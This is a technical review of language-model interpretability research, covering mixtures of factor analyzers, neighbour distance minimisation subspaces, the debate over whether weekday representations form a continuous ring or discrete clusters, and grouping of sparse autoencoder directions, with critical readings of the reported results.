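Suppose two equally common regions in the plane have centroids (0, 0) and (6, 3). Each has the single loading (3, 0) and noise of variance 1 in both coordinates, so its members have variance 10 horizontally and 1 vertically. The point x = (5, 0) is 5 units from the first centroid and 3.2 from the second, so k-means assigns it to the second. The normal density instead divides each squared difference by the variance in that coordinate, which gives 25/10 = 2.5 for the first region and 1/10 + 9/1 = 9.1 for the second. The first density is higher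 by a factor of e^((9.1 − 2.5)/2), about 27, so the first region has a responsibility of 0.96. A mixture can therefore keep long parallel strips whole where k-means tends to cut across them.

The best estimate of the point's position within its region is

ẑ = (I + WᵀΨ⁻¹W)⁻¹ WᵀΨ⁻¹(x − μ)

which here is 3 × 5 / (1 + 9) = 1.5. The model therefore rebuilds x as (0, 0) + 1.5 × (3, 0) = (4.5, 0) and attributes the remaining 0.5 to noise.

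With more than one loading, the data determine the subspace that the loadings span but not the loadings themselves. For any rotation Q, WQ gives the same covariance as W, because (WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WWᵀ. A single loading therefore need not correspond to anything in the language model.

### Narrow and broad regions

Shafran and colleagues trained twelve mixtures, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Every region had ten loadings. They trained each mixture on 100 million activations on text from the Pile, which was also used for the k-means tree.

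Some regions were narrow, meaning their typical members shared one token or a fixed phrase. One region in Gemma covered the word "developing". Adding its first loading to an activation raised the model's scores for words such as "symptoms" and "leukemia". Adding the second raised scores for "countries" and "nations", and adding the third raised scores for vocabulary from drug development. K-means can represent differences like these only by splitting the word's activations into more clusters.

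Other regions were broad and covered a theme such as film genres or emotions. As the number of regions grew, Gemma's became mostly narrow, while most of Llama's stayed broad even with 32,000 regions. Shafran and colleagues conclude that Llama's activations cluster more by meaning and Gemma's more by token. But their examples of broad regions in Llama include American city names, body organs, and catheters and needles. These are groups of related words, so the result is consistent with the earlier finding that clusters of raw activations mostly follow the current word and the vocabulary of a topic.

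Neighbouring regions often shared a theme. For each of 670 regions, Shafran and colleagues took the three regions with the nearest centroids and asked GPT-5-mini how many shared its theme. At least one did in 61% of cases, at least two in 36%, and all three in 20%, so about 39% of all the neighbours matched. They did not compare this with a baseline of randomly chosen regions. Random regions would presumably match much less often, since there are thousands of regions on many subjects, but GPT-5-mini also accepted themes that were only related, so the chance rate may not be negligible.

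### Interpretability and reconstruction

The mixture explains an activation with two vectors, the centroid μₖ and the offset Wₖẑ, whereas an SAE adds up many features. Shafran and colleagues measured how much of each explanation people could make sense of. If the explanation is a sum of vectors vᵢ, their score is

(sum of ‖vᵢ‖ over the interpretable parts) / (sum of ‖vᵢ‖ over all parts)

The average over 50 activations was 0.96 for the mixtures and 0.29 for public SAEs trained on the same two models.

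The gap probably overstates the difference, because the two methods were tested differently. An SAE feature counted as interpretable if a language model judged that its published description fitted the text around the token. For the offset in a mixture, graduate students judged whether the activations closest to x within the region shared a concept that the farthest ones lacked. A good SAE feature can fail the first test because its description is poor, while the second test didn't require a description written in advance. The centroid also includes whatever all activations have in common, so it may often be much longer than the offset, and one favourable judgement about it would then account for most of the score.

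Reconstruction error allows a fairer comparison, although it doesn't measure interpretability. K-means centroids alone had 1.3 to 1.5 times the squared error of a mixture with the same number of regions, so the loadings removed roughly a quarter to a third of the k-means error. Shafran and colleagues write that SAEs had lower error than the mixtures in every setting, but this doesn't match their figures. At layer 8 of Llama, the SAE's error was 0.023 and the largest mixture's was 0.004. Even k-means had lower error than the SAE there, which suggests a problem with that SAE or with how they applied it. The largest mixture also had slightly lower error at layer 18 of Gemma, but the SAE had lower error in the other two layers.

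### Locating a variable

A stricter test is whether a method can isolate one variable and change it without disturbing the rest. Shafran and colleagues used two tasks from MIB, a public benchmark. In RAVEL, the variable is the continent, country or language associated with an entity. In MCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, it is the position of the right answer among the options. They replaced only the part of the activation that supposedly holds the variable with the same part from another prompt, and checked whether the model's answer changed as it should.

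The table gives the accuracy in percent. The last two methods are supervised. Desiderata-based masking (DBM) learns which coordinates to exchange, and distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace.

| Model and variable | PCA | SAE | Mixture | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
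| Gemma-2-2B, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat the SAE in every row and PCA in all but one, and it scored slightly higher than the best supervised method on continents. However, Shafran and colleagues trained new mixtures on the benchmark's own texts instead of using the large ones trained on the Pile. The new mixtures had 25 or 50 regions for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for MCQA, and labels were then used to select the relevant components. Labels were also used to select the SAE features, but the SAEs had learned their directions from general text.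 Training on the benchmark's texts helped the mixture a good deal, so these scores are weak evidence of what it would find in a generic search.

Shafran and colleagues ran two further experiments that help explain where the gains came from. In the first, run on Gemma, they let the selection use only the centroids. RAVEL scores barely changed (86, 64 and 59), but accuracy on answer position fell from 80% to 39%. In the second, they replaced the mixture with one factor analyzer for the whole space. The single analyzer matched the mixture on RAVEL but reached only 35% on answer position in both models.

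Shafran and colleagues take the first result to mean that a region's location captures continent, country and language. But the second shows that a single low-dimensional subspace works just as well for these variables, so the RAVEL results are no reason to prefer regions. The multiple-choice result is much better evidence for the mixture, because the centroids and the single subspace scored only 35 to 39%. That is no better than the full mixture in the first 17 layers of Gemma (36 to 47%), before its accuracy jumped to 80%.

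### Steering towards a centroid

To steer with a mixture, Shafran and colleagues moved an activation part of the way to a centroid:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμₖ

The steering test used 250 randomly chosen centroids or SAE features at each layer. Each model continued the words "I think that", and a language model rated the continuations from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well they expressed the intended concept. The final score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best of 15 steering strengths.

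In Gemma, the median score for centroids was about twice that for SAE features. In Llama, it was about a third higher overall, but the advantage did not hold at layer 8. Centroids also beat difference in means in most settings. Prompting and a trained steering method called ReFT-r1 did better than either. Adding regions did not consistently improve results.

The scores were low in absolute terms. In a preliminary test at layer 18 of Gemma, centroids averaged 0.24 and SAE features 0.195. Adding the centroid to the activation, instead of moving the activation towards the centroid, roughly halved the centroids' score to 0.124, as one would expect if a centroid represents a location rather than a direction.

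Each method also produced its own concepts, which may have differed in difficulty. "Superheroes" is probably easier to express after "I think that" than many SAE features. Training starts from k-means centroids, so steering towards those would have been the natural baseline, but Shafran and colleagues compared the mixture with k-means only on reconstruction. It's therefore unclear how much the factor analyzers contributed to steering.

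### One region at a time

A mixture assumes that each activation comes from a single region, and that each region is flat with normally distributed members. The large mixtures also assume that ten loadings are enough for every region. A mixture still assigns an activation unlike any from the training texts to some region, even if none fits it.

The diagonal noise matrix Ψ also treats the individual coordinates as special, since rotating the whole space would change which noise the model can describe. Elhage and colleagues argued that the residual stream's coordinates have no special status. Even so, a diagonal Ψ may help in practice, because a few coordinates do take extreme values and Ψ can assign them a large variance, which reduces their influence on how points are assigned.

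The single-region assumption fails if activations are sums of several independent features. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested this case on artificial data in which every point was the sum of a few points from known shapes, such as circles and spheres. An SAE recovered about 53% of the variance in each shape's contribution, while the paper's own methods, which switch whole groups of directions on or off, recovered 93% to 97%. The mixture of factor analyzers, like the SAE, broke the shapes up or collapsed them. Fel and colleagues built the data to match the assumptions of their own methods, so the test doesn't show that real activations are sums of this kind. Their work on real networks is mainly about vision models.

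Even so, a mixture has the same problem as exemplars with the example of words that vary by colour, language and grammatical role, since no single region would represent French. A method that gave each property its own subspace would need only three subspaces for this example. *MAxBench* (2026) uses labels to pick the region that best fits a concept from a mixture of 9,000, but labels can't create a region that the mixture lacks.

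### Neighbour distance minimisation

In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) search for such subspaces without labels. They start from the idea that many features exclude one another. For example, the previous token can't be both "the" and "under". Such features can share a few dimensions in superposition without interfering. Features that often occur together, such as a particular previous token and a particular topic, would interfere if they shared dimensions, so training should push them into perpendicular subspaces.

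Huang and Hahn observed this in a small network they trained to compress 40 features into 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20, and at most one feature in each group was present at a time. The network stored the two groups in perpendicular subspaces and used superposition within each. The separation was weaker when each group was absent from 75% of inputs, because features from different groups then rarely occurred together.

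Distances between activations can reveal these subspaces. Suppose activations encode one of 100 previous tokens in one subspace and one of 100 topics in another. There are 10,000 combinations, so in a sample of 1,000 activations, only about one in ten shares both its previous token and its topic with another. Most activations therefore have no close neighbours in the full space. But each shares its previous token with about ten others, and in the subspace that encodes the previous token, all of these lie close together. If we tilt that subspace so that it mixes the two properties, an activation's position depends on both again, and most activations no longer have close neighbours.

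Neighbour distance minimisation looks for the rotation that brings neighbours closest. It multiplies every activation h by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects the space, and divides the resulting coordinates into blocks. Write hₙ⁽ˢ⁾ for the part of the n-th rotated activation that falls in block s, and let n* be the activation closest to it within that block. Training adjusts R to minimise

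(1/N) Σₛ Σₙ ‖hₙ⁽ˢ⁾ − hₙ*⁽ˢ⁾‖

The nearest neighbour n* may differ in each block. R can't lower the sum by shrinking the data, because an orthogonal matrix preserves all distances in the full space.

The objective also has an interpretation in terms of information. Distances to nearest neighbours provide an estimate of entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a set of values is. The dependence among the blocks X₁, X₂, … is

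C = Σₛ H(Xₛ) − H(X)

where H is entropy and X is the whole activation. Rotation doesn't change H(X), so lowering the entropy of the blocks makes them more independent. The argument is only approximate, since the entropy estimate uses the logarithm of each distance and the training objective doesn't. Huang and Hahn tried including the logarithm and found that it didn't help.

The algorithm also has to determine the number and size of the blocks. In GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 coordinates, training starts with 24 blocks of 32 dimensions. At intervals, the algorithm estimates the mutual information between each pair of blocks, which measures how much can be learned about one from the other. It merges pairs whose mutual information exceeds a threshold set for their size, and stops when no such pair remains. On the small network with 40 features, this method recovered the two groups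 almost perfectly. On networks with 160 and 400 features, a few blocks still mixed groups because training had settled on an imperfect rotation.

### What the subspaces hold in GPT-2

To interpret a subspace, Huang and Hahn project an activation onto it and look for neighbours, which are other activations whose projections point the same way. They searched about 1.2 million activations from the fifth layer of GPT-2 Small. One activation came from the word "a", right after "under", in a passage about licences. Its neighbours in one subspace came from other occurrences of "a". In three other subspaces, they came from tokens that followed "under", tokens at around the 118th position in their texts, and tokens in passages about licences and permissions.

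The current word dominates distances in the full space, but the topic and the position each had a 32-dimensional subspace where the current word no longer dominated distances. A researcher could run a clustering algorithm inside each subspace, and Huang and Hahn point out that a sparse autoencoder limited to one active feature would do roughly that.

Some subspaces were less clear. Five of the eleven at this layer encoded slightly different mixtures of the most recent tokens, and two had no convincing interpretation. At the tenth layer, four of thirteen remained unexplained.

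Huang and Hahn also tested whether GPT-2 uses the subspaces, on tasks where earlier research had traced the model's computation. In one task, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They ran the model on a prompt with the names in another order and copied the activations in one subspace at a time into the original run. If the partition is good, copying one subspace should change the answer and copying the others should have little effect. In the test for the previous token, copying the most important subspace changed the gap between the two names' scores by 3.60, and copying the next most important changed it by 0.03.

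They summarised five such tests with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. It is 0 if all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 if one subspace has the entire effect. They also divided the effects by each subspace's dimension and variance, so that a partition couldn't score well by putting everything into one large block.

| Partition of GPT-2's activations | Average Gini coefficient |
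|---|---|
| Neighbour distance minimisation | 0.71 |
| Subspaces from clusters of SAE features | 0.56 |
| PCA, two orderings | 0.38 and 0.32 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| Original coordinates | 0.21 |

The 0.71 is the best score from 24 combinations of settings, the worst of which scored 0.52. Huang and Hahn used these same tests to choose the best combination. The SAE score is also the best of several. With a different collection of training text, the scores for the two best settings of neighbour distance minimisation fell to about 0.6. Training used no labels, but the choice of settings relied on knowing what the model computes, which nobody knows for a new model.

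### Memory and context in larger models

In the experiments on larger models, Huang and Hahn gave Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B a false statement, such as that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and then asked which field his prize was in. The model could copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics" from training. One altered prompt replaced both mentions of Planck with an invented name, so the model had no fact about that person to recall. Another replaced only the first mention, so the false statement was about someone else.

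Without intervention, Qwen gave the answer from the prompt about 60% of the time. Copying one 256-dimensional subspace from the first altered prompt raised this to 100%, while copying the same subspace from the second had no effect. A different subspace, with 64 dimensions, affected only the use of the prompt. Gemma also had subspaces that affected one source of the answer and hardly affected the other. With random rotations, PCA or the original coordinates, subspaces that affected one source usually affected the other too.

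This is good evidence that the partition separates something the models use, but it doesn't show exactly what each subspace encodes. Researchers haven't traced this computation in either model, and a subspace could matter because it records that a name has appeared before. Huang and Hahn again tried several settings and kept the best. Each layer took about eight hours on one H100, a data-centre processor, so trying a larger model would be feasible.

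### What a fixed partition assumes

Neighbour distance minimisation assumes that the subspaces are perpendicular. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives this some theoretical support, as it predicts one perpendicular subspace for each independent factor behind the text. But many properties of real text are correlated, as topic and vocabulary are, and a model may have more groups of features than it can fit in perpendicular subspaces. When Huang and Hahn gave a small network four groups and only ten dimensions, it stored two of the groups in superposition with each other, so no rotation could separate them.

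The starting blocks also set a minimum size of 32 dimensions in GPT-2, 64 in Qwen and 72 in Gemma. A property with few possible values, such as sentiment, might need only one or two dimensions, so it would share a block with other information. Smaller blocks might fix this, but Huang and Hahn didn't have the computing power to test many sizes.

Finally, the partition is the same for every token in every text, whereas a mixture of factor analyzers gives each region its own directions. One subspace in GPT-2 suggests that a fixed partition may be too rigid. When an uncommon token had already appeared in the text, its activation in this subspace showed that it was a repeat. Otherwise, the subspace encoded only the current token. Huang and Hahn suggest that training may have failed to separate two subspaces, or that the model may use the same dimensions for different purposes in different texts.

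## The ring of weekdays: one continuous circle or seven clusters

Several language models place the seven days of the week in calendar order around a circle in a single plane, instead of giving each day its own direction. Sunday's neighbours on the circle are Saturday and Monday. Engels and colleagues found this circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B without labels, by clustering sparse autoencoder directions instead of activations. The circle became the standard example of a feature that isn't a single direction. Later studies reach different conclusions about whether it is a continuous ring, on which a point between Monday and Tuesday has a meaning, or seven clusters that lie on a circle.

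### Features that cannot be split

Any point on a circle has an x-coordinate and a y-coordinate, and one could call each of these a feature. Engels and colleagues therefore needed a test of whether two dimensions belong together. In their definition, a feature's value f is a short list of numbers. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of f separates it into two parts, a and b, that either never occur together or vary independently, so that

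p(a, b) = p(a)p(b)

A plane that stores latitude and longitude contains two features, because the two are roughly independent. A plane can also contain separate features that never occur together, such as dog breeds that each have their own direction. The days on a circle fit neither description. At any rotation of the plane, knowing a day's x-coordinate narrows its y-coordinate to at most two values, and most days need both coordinates.

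Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues used two scores. The separability index is the mutual information between a and b at whichever rotation makes it smallest. It is near zero if the feature splits into independent parts. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside one thin, straight band:

M = max over v and c of P(|v · f + c| < 0.1 √E[(v · f + c)²])

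where v is a direction and c is an offset. A feature that can't be split should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

These scores can't distinguish a ring from seven clusters, though. If the days form seven tight, evenly spaced and equally common clusters on a circle, the band can hold two of them, because a straight line crosses a circle at most twice. M is then 2/7, or about 0.29. If the points fill the whole circle evenly, the best band holds about 22% of them, so M is about 0.22. Both values are low, and in both cases one coordinate nearly determines the other. Engels and colleagues accept this because their definition doesn't require continuity.

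### Circles among SAE directions

An SAE could represent a circle with two directions, but nearly every point would need both. Because training penalises each active direction, a large SAE tends to learn many directions spread around the circle, each covering a short arc. Neighbouring directions have a high cosine similarity, so an algorithm that groups similar directions should collect the whole circle in one cluster. When Engels and colleagues tried this on artificial data with two circles in perpendicular planes, the clusters matched the planes exactly.

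For each cluster of directions in a real model, the researchers rebuilt the activations using only those directions, skipping any activation where none of those directions was active. They then ran PCA on the rebuilt activations and looked for shapes that couldn't be split.

"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" sorted the roughly 25,000 directions of a layer 7 SAE in GPT-2 Small into 1,000 clusters. Inspecting about half of these by eye turned up circles for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the 20th century. The paper also ranked all 1,000 clusters by the separability index multiplied by 1 − M. The days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th, so someone who checked only the top 30 would have seen all three. The ranking is somewhat fragile, because another way of combining the same two scores put the months 105th. The circles usually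 appeared in a cluster's second and third principal components, while the first mostly reflected how strongly the cluster was active.

The Mistral 7B SAE had 65,536 directions, too many for the same clustering algorithm to handle easily, so Engels and colleagues linked each direction to the two most similar to it, deleted every link with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and counted each connected group as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters at layer 8. They inspected about 2,000 of them and found the days and months again, but no other clear examples.

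The result depends on the threshold for deleting links. If it is too low, all the directions merge into one cluster, and if it is too high, every direction is separate. The weekday cluster exists only in a range between these extremes, which Engels and colleagues describe as reasonably stable. The number of links per direction made little difference. But they judged each setting by how well it reproduced the weekday cluster they already had, and a researcher looking for an unknown shape would have no known cluster to compare with.

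Engels and colleagues could not explain why they found so few of these shapes. They may have failed to recognise some of the high-scoring clusters, or most such features may need more than two dimensions, which their tests did not cover. Their clustering may also have been too weak, and grouping directions partly by how often they are active together might find more. Or few such features may exist.

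### Changing the day on the circle

To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly. Mistral 7B got 31 and 125 right. GPT-2 got 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, even though its activations also form circles for weekdays and months. A circle can arise from regularities in the training text, so its presence doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

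For Llama and Mistral, they took the activations at the day's name, reduced them to five dimensions with PCA, and fitted a linear map that sent day number α to the point

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

They then moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside that plane with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day, so two dimensions carried nearly all the information the model used about the day.

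Intervening on the plane from the SAE clusters also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, Engels and colleagues subtracted the new answer's score from the old answer's, so a negative number means the intervention succeeded. The average was −2.58 for a plane fitted with labels and −2.01 for the SAE's plane. When they applied both planes at layer 6 without refitting, the plane fitted with labels stopped working (0.03), while the SAE's still gave −2.32. This may be because the SAE was trained on a billion tokens of varied text, while the other plane was fitted on only 49 questions.

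### Addition instead of rotation

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama-3.1-8B does calendar arithmetic by adding ordinary numbers. To work out six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. If days lie on a circle, a model could instead add three days by rotating three sevenths of a turn, and small transformers trained only on modular arithmetic do something like this.

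They located the calculation with distributed alignment search, the supervised method that learns which subspace holds a variable. At the last token of the question, just before the MLP of layer 18, they could replace the starting day or the number of days with the value from another question, and the answer changed as intended more than 98% of the time. Just after that MLP, they could replace the resulting day equally well. Yet they found no circle of days at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the addition had taken place, though the circle was present throughout at the name of the starting day.

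Feucht and colleagues then copied the intermediate result between tasks. When they copied it from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model usually output 14, and sometimes 114. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although both sums correspond to March. In the other direction, copying the result of 6 + 8 into a month question usually produced February.

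The circles involved in the sums are circles of numbers. The model represents a number n by its angle, 2πn/T, on several circles with periods T of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The numbers 4 and 14 have the same position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, but different positions on the circle with period 20. None of the circles has a period of 7 or 12.

Only 28 of the MLP's neurons, about 0.2%, perform most of this computation for every task. For questions about adding one to seven days, setting those 28 to zero cut accuracy from 92% to 41%, while setting all the MLP's other neurons to zero lowered it only to 90%.

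The model's mistakes also fit this account. Llama-3.1-8B answered every month question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 68% of them when the sum was from 13 to 24, whereas a rotation would be no harder when it passes the end of the year. The drop for days was much smaller, from 95% to 88%, so this argument is weaker for the weekday ring.

Weekdays are the messiest case in other ways too. When Feucht and colleagues copied weekday results into ordinary sums, the numbers came out as if Monday were 5. When they steered the number circles directly, the results were most consistent with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. They studied only one model, tested only forward addition, and did not work out how the model converts a sum into a day.

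These findings are consistent with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, who changed the day at its own token, before any addition. The circle can represent the starting day without being used to compute the sum. A second circle, which represents the answer, appears at the last token near the end of the network. Studies that seem to disagree about "the weekday ring" have often measured different circles.

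### Steering along a fitted curve

The main evidence for continuity comes from the circle of answers. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions like those above and took the activations at the last token of layer 28 of 32. They averaged the activations for each correct answer and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They did the same for the model's outputs, treating the probabilities of the seven days and the combined probability of everything else as a point in eight-dimensional space. The outputs also form a loop, because the model gives most of its leftover probability to the days on either side of its answer.

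The curves make it possible to compare two ways of steering the model from one day to another. Linear steering follows the straight line between the two days' averages, while manifold steering follows the curve. On a circle of radius 1, Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart, so the midpoint of the straight line is only 0.22 from the centre, where no day lies. Manifold steering moved the model's answer from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday, while linear steering made probability jump between days that aren't neighbours. On a measure of how far the outputs strayed from the curve of normal outputs, manifold steering scored 0.34 and linear steering 0.93.

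Wurgaft and colleagues also chose a path along the curve of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, starting from a straight line. The resulting path bent towards the curve of activations. Its R² was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line and 1 for a perfect match. This is the more convincing result, because the search used only the model's outputs and did not have to follow the curve of activations.

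Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.89 when distances between activations were measured in straight lines. But seven averages give few distances to compare, so the calculation also used four points between every pair of days, taken from the fitted curves rather than from observed activations or outputs. The steering methods also differed in more than their paths. Linear steering replaced the whole activation, while manifold steering replaced only its 64 main components. Preserving the rest of the original activation may have helped keep the outputs normal.

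The larger problem is that smooth steering so close to the output doesn't require a continuous concept. If each day's score is roughly a dot product between the activation and a vector for that day, the scores change gradually as steering moves the activation. Probability then shifts smoothly from Monday to Tuesday, even if the model never produces an activation between those for the two days on its own.

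### Steps between the days

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, moved the intervention to the start of the network. They fitted the same kind of curve to layer 2 activations at the day's name in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They then steered around the curve in equal steps and measured the effect at the full stop in layer 28. The effect came in jumps, changing little with steps near a day and a lot with steps between two days.

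They repeated this on the arithmetic questions Wurgaft and colleagues had used. Steering the day's name at layer 2 again gave jumps, and steering the last token at layer 28 gave a smooth change. Both observations are therefore correct, but the smooth change seems to depend on steering near the output.

To measure sensitivity more generally, Gupta and colleagues calculated the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how tiny changes at layer 2 affect layer 28. Its overall size had seven minima, one at each day. The low-sensitivity regions extended inwards and outwards from the circle like the spokes of a wheel. Earlier studies had found that models are usually less sensitive to small changes around the activations that real text produces, so Gupta and colleagues interpret the minima as seven states the model uses, separated by activations that real text rarely produces.

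The table shows how many times more sensitive layer 28 (or layer 42 in GPT-2 XL) was between the days than at them.

| Direction of the change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, perpendicular to the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

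The contrast along the ring is large in Llama and Mistral. In other directions it is modest, and in GPT-2 XL it is absent. The evidence that activations on the arcs are generally unusual for these models is therefore much weaker than the evidence for jumps along the ring.

Jumps could also arise from a continuous ring if later layers round each position to the nearest day. Gupta and colleagues partly guarded against this by using sentences that don't call for a day as the next word. Day names had only 2% of the next-word probability at the full stop, compared with 74% in the arithmetic questions. Removing the day names from the output shrank the jumps but didn't eliminate them. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows what causes regions of low sensitivity, or whether such regions reliably mark the activations that real text produces.

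### Times of day and uncertain dates

If the ring is continuous, the points between the days should also represent something, most obviously time. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation for Monday towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. They took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously.

Gupta and colleagues saw the same shifts in Llama with sentences that gave a clock time. The shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the ring represented time evenly through the week, midnight would be about 26 degrees from noon. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Nearly all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the ring.

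They also tested whether the small shifts affect the model's predictions, using unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Steering the activations along the ring, up to halfway to the next or previous day, changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Steering equally far along a direction from early to late, with its component along the ring removed, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. So the representation of time of day that Llama uses is not a position on the ring.

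Uncertainty about the date is another candidate. Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences that favoured one day over another to varying degrees, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became more equally likely, the activation at the full stop moved towards the centre of the ring. For pairs two days apart, its distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius. Its angle stayed close to that of one of the two days, and most activations switched to the other day's angle when the sentence favoured that day.

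A position between two days on the ring could hardly represent uncertainty between days that aren't neighbours, since the point halfway from Monday to Wednesday is Tuesday. The continuous account is most plausible for neighbouring days, but their two groups of activations were too close together to separate cleanly. In ordinary web text, the day was also hard to read from activations after its name, so the pattern at the full stop may partly result from these artificial sentences.

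Wurgaft and colleagues found similar evidence in a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. When they asked it to add larger numbers of days, its answers became less certain, and the activations for different ranges of numbers formed separate circles stacked into a curved cylinder. The position around each circle still corresponded to the day, and uncertainty varied from one circle to the next.

Words other than the names of days and months may be the best candidates for something between two days or months. In Mistral's SAE clusters, Engels and colleagues found "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. Gupta and colleagues read activations only at the names of days and at later tokens in the same sentences, so their tests don't cover these words. But a weekend includes both days, so its position may reflect an average of the two more than a point in time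 between them.

### What context hides

Template sentences can't show where the activations for days fall in ordinary writing, so Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 web page excerpts, each 16 tokens long and ending in the name of a day. They used a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the ring, then projected the layer 28 activations of the rest onto that plane.

The seven days were no longer distinct. Activations for the same day had a root-mean-square distance of 0.65 ring radii from their average, while the averages of neighbouring days were only 0.90 ring radii apart. If the scatter is normal and equal in every direction, its standard deviation along the line between two neighbouring averages is 0.65/√2, or about 0.46, slightly more than the distance of 0.45 from each average to the boundary halfway between them. Assigning each activation to the nearest day's average would then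 misplace nearly a third of them. Someone who saw only this picture might conclude that activations fill the arcs between the days.

Gupta and colleagues replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days, which gave seven texts with identical context. If context c shifts every day by the same vector s(c), the activation for day d is

x(c, d) = s(c) + m(d) + e(c, d)

where m(d) is the day's usual position and e(c, d) is whatever depends on the particular combination. Subtracting the average of the seven versions removes s(c) completely. The scatter within each day fell from 0.65 to 0.23, and seven separate clusters appeared. Measured by squared distance, almost seven eighths of the original scatter was a shift that all seven days shared. By the same calculation as before, fewer than 1% of activations would now be closer to the wrong day.

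The sets of seven lined up without being rotated, so context mostly moves the whole ring without turning it. Once this shared shift is removed, the clusters are very compact. This is the strongest evidence that ordinary text doesn't fill the arcs, although it comes from only one model and one layer. The number of clusters isn't evidence, because every text ended in one of seven words. Gupta and colleagues also point out that days are already discrete, and that a continuous concept such as colour might give a different result.

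K-means on the original activations could not have made this correction. To write the other six versions of each excerpt, Gupta and colleagues had to know that the last word was the property of interest and which words could replace it. Ordinary centring, which subtracts one overall average, would not help because s(c) differs from text to text. This scatter was also within a plane they had already chosen to show the days. The other 4,094 dimensions vary with context too, and a generic search has to work in all of them at once.

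An SAE may partly substitute for matched sentences. When Engels and colleagues rebuilt activations from one cluster of directions, they discarded everything the SAE had assigned to other features, which probably included much of the context. This may partly explain why they could see the circle without matched sentences, though neither study measured how much of the scatter this step removes.

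## Grouping the directions of a sparse autoencoder

The weekday circle appeared in groups of SAE directions, not in groups of activations. An activation combines many features, so it doesn't fit into a single cluster. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) points out that most earlier methods for finding subspaces and curved shapes in data assign every point to exactly one of them. Ideally, each direction in an SAE's dictionary does belong to just one subspace or shape, so the number of groups doesn't grow with the number of feature combinations.

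The SAE's mistakes carry over to the groups, which also depend on how one measures the similarity of two directions. Researchers have compared where directions point, using cosine similarity, and when they are active.

### Three scales in Gemma-2-2B

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) first looked for parallelograms like the one that "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" roughly form in word embeddings. If the same displacement leads from each country to its capital, the step from "Austria" to "Vienna" should match the step from "Switzerland" to "Bern". They ran k-means on the differences between pairs of SAE directions, hoping that each cluster would contain pairs with the same relation, but found mostly noise.

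To understand why, Li and colleagues looked at layer 0 activations for pairs of words with known relations. The differences between these activations varied most with word length. From "Austria" to "Vienna" the length drops by one letter, and from "Switzerland" to "Bern" it drops by seven, so the two activation differences diverge even if they share a country-to-capital part. They removed such distractions with linear discriminant analysis (LDA). Given labels for the relations, LDA keeps the directions along which different relations are far apart compared with the spread within each relation. This made the clusters much tighter and the parallelograms much clearer.

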